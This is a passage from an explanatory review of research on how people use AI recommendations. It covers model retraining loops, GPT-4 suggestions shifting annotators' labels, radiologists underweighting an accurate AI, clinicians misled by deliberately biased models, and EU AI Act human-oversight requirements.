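Most of the improvement comes in the first round, because people were already good at the task. People with a model do slightly worse in that round than people without one, and about 1.7 points better by the third. The company therefore gains much less from the whole process than the full rise from 72% to 92%.

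### What real retraining might change

Sühr and colleagues trained all six models in advance on optimal solutions rather than retraining them on participants' decisions, partly because running a new study after each round would have been expensive. The models therefore didn't copy human mistakes, and people may have found the models' own mistakes easier to correct. The researchers think it unlikely that models trained on human decisions would produce the same sequence of results.

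Real models also don't learn perfectly. Suppose each retraining lost one percentage point of quality. On the straight line used above, the model would settle at about 91.5% instead of 92.7%, and people using it would still score about 92.5%. The loss does little harm here because people's scores depend only weakly on the model's. But for the doctor who accepts 90% of wrong recommendations, the same loss would lower the model's stable accuracy from 67% to 60%.

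People may also change between rounds. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) found signs that people who had marked faces in videos with a model's help may have lost some skill when they later worked without it. If people become worse at correcting a model, the characteristic function gets worse over time. Beck and colleagues also cite Glickman and Sharot (2024), who found that interacting with a biased AI strengthened people's own biases.

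Explanations may be less useful in this loop than in settings where people find out whether they were right, because a company that can't see the right answers can't give its staff that feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that when people got feedback on outcomes, explanations were associated with people and AI doing better together than either did alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with the two doing worse together than the better one did alone. The experiments differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause.

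### When the test moves towards the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied how a model's suggestions change the data that a company might use to train or test it. Their 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations. Half of the excerpts came from New York discussions of vaccine decisions and community resources, and half from discussions in Boston. Some annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or another language model, and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

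For the New York excerpts, annotators who worked without suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. Those who saw its suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Annotators without suggestions gave 4 of 200 excerpts the label for basing decisions on data, while those with suggestions gave it to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels people had chosen alone and 0.79 against those they had chosen after seeing the model's suggestions.

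Because these labels are partly a matter of opinion, the experiment can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. But it does show that a model's measured performance can rise without the model improving. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering, in which predictions influence the people they are about. A company that tests its model only against decisions the model has influenced can't tell whether learning or steering raised its measured performance.

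Agreement among staff isn't a reliable check either, because people who see the same suggestion may all make the same mistake. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm diagnoses, following up with patients, or at least training only on cases where the company is confident of the answer. Even a random sample of verified cases would let the company check, before training the next model, whether the doctors' final decisions are more accurate than the current model's answers.

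## Do the findings hold for professionals at work?

Most of the experiments so far paid online workers small sums for unfamiliar tasks. A radiologist or a loan officer has years of training, may know things about a case that the model doesn't, and could lose a job or face a lawsuit over a bad decision. In the acceptance rule, training raises P_H and the risk to their careers raises the stakes, so both should make professionals more willing to do the work themselves. A heavy caseload has the opposite effect, because time spent on one case leaves less for the others.

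The strongest evidence comes from medicine. Like online workers, clinicians often follow wrong recommendations, and explanations do little to improve their accuracy. But radiologists in one large experiment gave too little weight to a good model, and medical training seems to offer some protection against persuasive explanations.

### Radiologists and an AI that most of them couldn't beat

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read old chest X-rays from Stanford University's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and the study's software resembled what they normally used. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether any needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories,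 cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

The researchers varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so the history gave radiologists the kind of extra knowledge that people are supposed to contribute.

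Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

| Shown with the X-ray | Average gap from the AI's probability | Average gap from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
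| Nothing | 21.2 points | 22.6 points |
| AI prediction | 17.2 points | 22.9 points |
| Clinical history | 21.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Both | 17.3 points | 22.1 points |

In the last column, the specialists' verdict counts as 100% if they judged the condition present and 0% if they didn't, so a smaller gap means better accuracy. The values in the lower three rows are the paper's baseline plus its estimated effects.

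When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their assessments moved towards those predictions but got no closer to the specialists' verdict. The radiologists also took about 4% longer. The clinical history produced a small but statistically significant improvement. Only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, so dislike of it doesn't explain these results.

### How more information made some readings worse

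The average effect of the AI was close to zero because gains on some cases cancelled losses on others. Radiologists did better with its help when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner worse off on average, so the radiologists must have been misusing the AI's predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined the two sources with this formula:

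new odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^*d*

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds that the patient has the condition. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1. The researchers estimated that *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. A prediction that should have quadrupled the odds therefore raised them by only about 43%, an underreaction the researchers call automation neglect.

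Automation neglect alone wouldn't have made any decisions worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, only not far enough. The harm came from radiologists also mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. Taken alone, that prediction multiplies the odds of the condition by about 3.9. But the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow on the X-ray and thinks the probability is 60%. Among patients whose X-rays look that suspicious, an AI score as low as 30% may be more common in those without the condition. In that case, she should lower her estimate. If she instead treats the score as independent evidence and uses the estimated weights,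 she raises her estimate to 67%.

The researchers sorted readings by comparing how the AI's evidence looks to someone who makes this mistake with what it actually adds to the radiologist's own reading.

| The AI's evidence, treated as independent | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI on the gap from the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
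| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighting these effects by their shares gives an increase of about 0.2 points, which matches the near-zero average. By the paper's estimates, an ideal reasoner would have narrowed the gap by almost 8 points, or about a third.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the sorting uses each radiologist's reading without the AI. A radiologist who happened to give an unusually low probability in that reading would probably give a higher one the next time, even without seeing a prediction. The losses on cases where the AI was uncertain don't have this problem, since the researchers identified those cases from the AI's prediction alone.

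The results also depend on whose opinion counts as correct. When the researchers used the other participants' judgments instead of the five specialists', the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Giving it little weight would then be a smaller mistake, although even a weaker AI can provide useful information. The main conclusion depends less on this choice than the AI's ranking does. Seeing the AI had no large average benefit under any of the alternative standards, with effects ranging from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse.

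### Bonuses, lawsuits and real patients

Some radiologists in the experiment, chosen at random, could win a $120 bonus. Their chance of winning was higher if their probabilities were closer to the specialists' verdicts. The researchers expected about 30% to win, so the bonus was worth about $36 on average. The companies that employed these radiologists received between $450 and $780 for 60 patients.

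| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI, without clinical history | 3.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Movement towards the AI, with clinical history | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant on its own, but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on the gap from the AI is not (p = 0.17). More reliance under performance pay would fit the price-estimation experiment, where people probably also gave an algorithm too little weight. The bonus had no detectable effect on radiologists' accuracy (p = 0.95) or on the time they spent.

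This doesn't show that professionals are indifferent to money. They could expect to earn most of the bonus with the accuracy they would have achieved anyway, and trying harder doesn't necessarily correct a misunderstanding of how two pieces of evidence overlap.

An experiment on old X-rays also carries no risk of a lawsuit or of harm to a patient. The lack of risk doesn't seem to have made the radiologists careless, because they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients. But this comparison can't show whether doctors would use the AI differently if a patient's health and their own liability depended on the answer.

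Fear of blame could make doctors willing to raise their estimate of a disease's probability after seeing the AI's prediction but reluctant to lower it, since missing a disease may look worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea, in which radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. But the radiologists lowered their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which this version can't explain. A weaker reluctance to lower estimates is still possible, especially in hospitals where doctors can be sued.

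### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

People usually hope that a doctor will combine the AI's prediction with what she knows about the patient. These radiologists had useful information that the AI's prediction didn't capture. At each level of the AI's prediction, they gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to those who didn't, even when they hadn't seen the prediction. But they lost much of the value of this information when they combined it with the AI's prediction.

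Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide cases between radiologists and AI if a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's is free. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI would still identify which cases need a radiologist.

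This advice depends on the radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have them use the AI's predictions in many more cases. Before starting, the radiologists had seen the AI's performance figures and 50 example predictions and had answered comprehension questions, so a short introduction isn't enough to prevent these mistakes. Practice with feedback might do more, but the experiment didn't test it.

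The calculation also covers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the cases assigned to them as they did in the experiment. A doctor who knows she gets only the cases that are difficult for the AI may read them differently.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

Radiologists who give a model too little weight overall can still follow it in some cases where it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by showing clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models.

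The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 226 of them also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were images showing what the model had used.

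McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that baseline.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Prediction and explanation | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy much more than the standard ones raised it. If these effects held for every patient, predictions without explanations would lower overall accuracy once more than about 20% of them came from the biased model. With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%, but this figure is less certain because the differences between the two groups are small.

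The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians had a chance to notice the bias. Clinicians who saw these explanations were still much less accurate than clinicians without AI. Some may not have understood what the highlighting meant. Others may have recognised that the reason was bad but still found the diagnosis plausible, or been unable to think of a better one.

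In the experiment with medical students, explanations increased the harm from wrong advice. Here the harm was slightly smaller with explanations, but the difference was too small to show that they helped. Neither result supports relying on explanations to protect patients from a faulty model.

Both the radiology experiment and this one used cases prepared for research. In a hospital, a clinician could examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, which might catch some of the errors. She would also have less time for each case and more interruptions, so the results could be better or worse in practice.

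### When training helps

In a smaller experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with highlighting that explained the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the highlighting, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Many experiments with online workers found the same pattern. The order of the steps may have exaggerated the AI's benefit, because the neurosurgeons also became more familiar with the task.

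*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that describes this experiment, rated only eight of about 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. Some studies also leave out incorrect advice, which matters most for measuring overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so an explanation that made people accept every recommendation would have looked helpful.

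Medical training seems to make people harder to persuade with fluent text. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives more detail on the *Nature Medicine* study of skin lesions, in which nearly 800 people used an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but also made them more likely to trust it when it was wrong. This persuasive effect was much weaker among people with clinical training, though it didn't disappear.

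DHInsights also reports that clinicians were more likely to resist explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. This protects patients when the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, but in the opposite case it would prevent a useful correction. The property professionals who estimated apartment prices also gave less weight to explanations that contradicted them, and some of these professionals were probably mistaken.

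GPT-4's written reasons swayed the MIT Solve screeners despite their expertise. They may have differed from physicians because a physician can compare a description of a skin lesion with the image and with lesions she has seen before, while the screeners' criteria were partly subjective. If so, training helps protect professionals when it lets them verify the reasons, but they may be as easy to persuade as anyone else when it doesn't.

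### Knowledge or overconfidence?

Professionals who override a model may have information the model lacks, or they may overestimate their own judgment. The radiologists' results suggest that both happen. They had useful information from the clinical history, but they gave the AI's predictions only about a quarter of the proper weight, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

More experienced or more accurate radiologists didn't reliably benefit more from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Martin (2026), which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more, as the acceptance rule predicts.

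Outside medicine, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company. The experiment compared two algorithms that helped employees decide on product quantities, one whose workings employees could understand and one whose workings they could not. As the title indicates, being able to understand an algorithm may lead to worse decisions.

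One possible reason is that employees who can follow a calculation feel qualified to correct it, as some participants in the bread-shop experiment seem to have done. Real employees may have more reason to feel this way, because they know about local events or changes in fashion that the algorithm's data doesn't include.

A study can isolate the effect of understanding only if the two algorithms are about equally accurate when followed without changes. Otherwise, employees could do worse with the understandable one simply because its recommendations are worse. A company can check this by comparing sales under each algorithm's original recommendations with sales after employees adjust them. If the adjustments raise sales on average, employees are adding knowledge. If they lower sales, the company should limit them or find out which kinds still help.

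### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and lending. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. But awareness may not be enough, since clinicians did badly with a biased model even when explanations highlighted what it was getting wrong. A warning about automation bias could also lead people like the radiologists, who already gave a good model too little weight, to rely on it even less. Hospitals and employers could test oversight by measuring whether people's final decisions are better than the system's own answers, and how many of the system's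 errors people catch.
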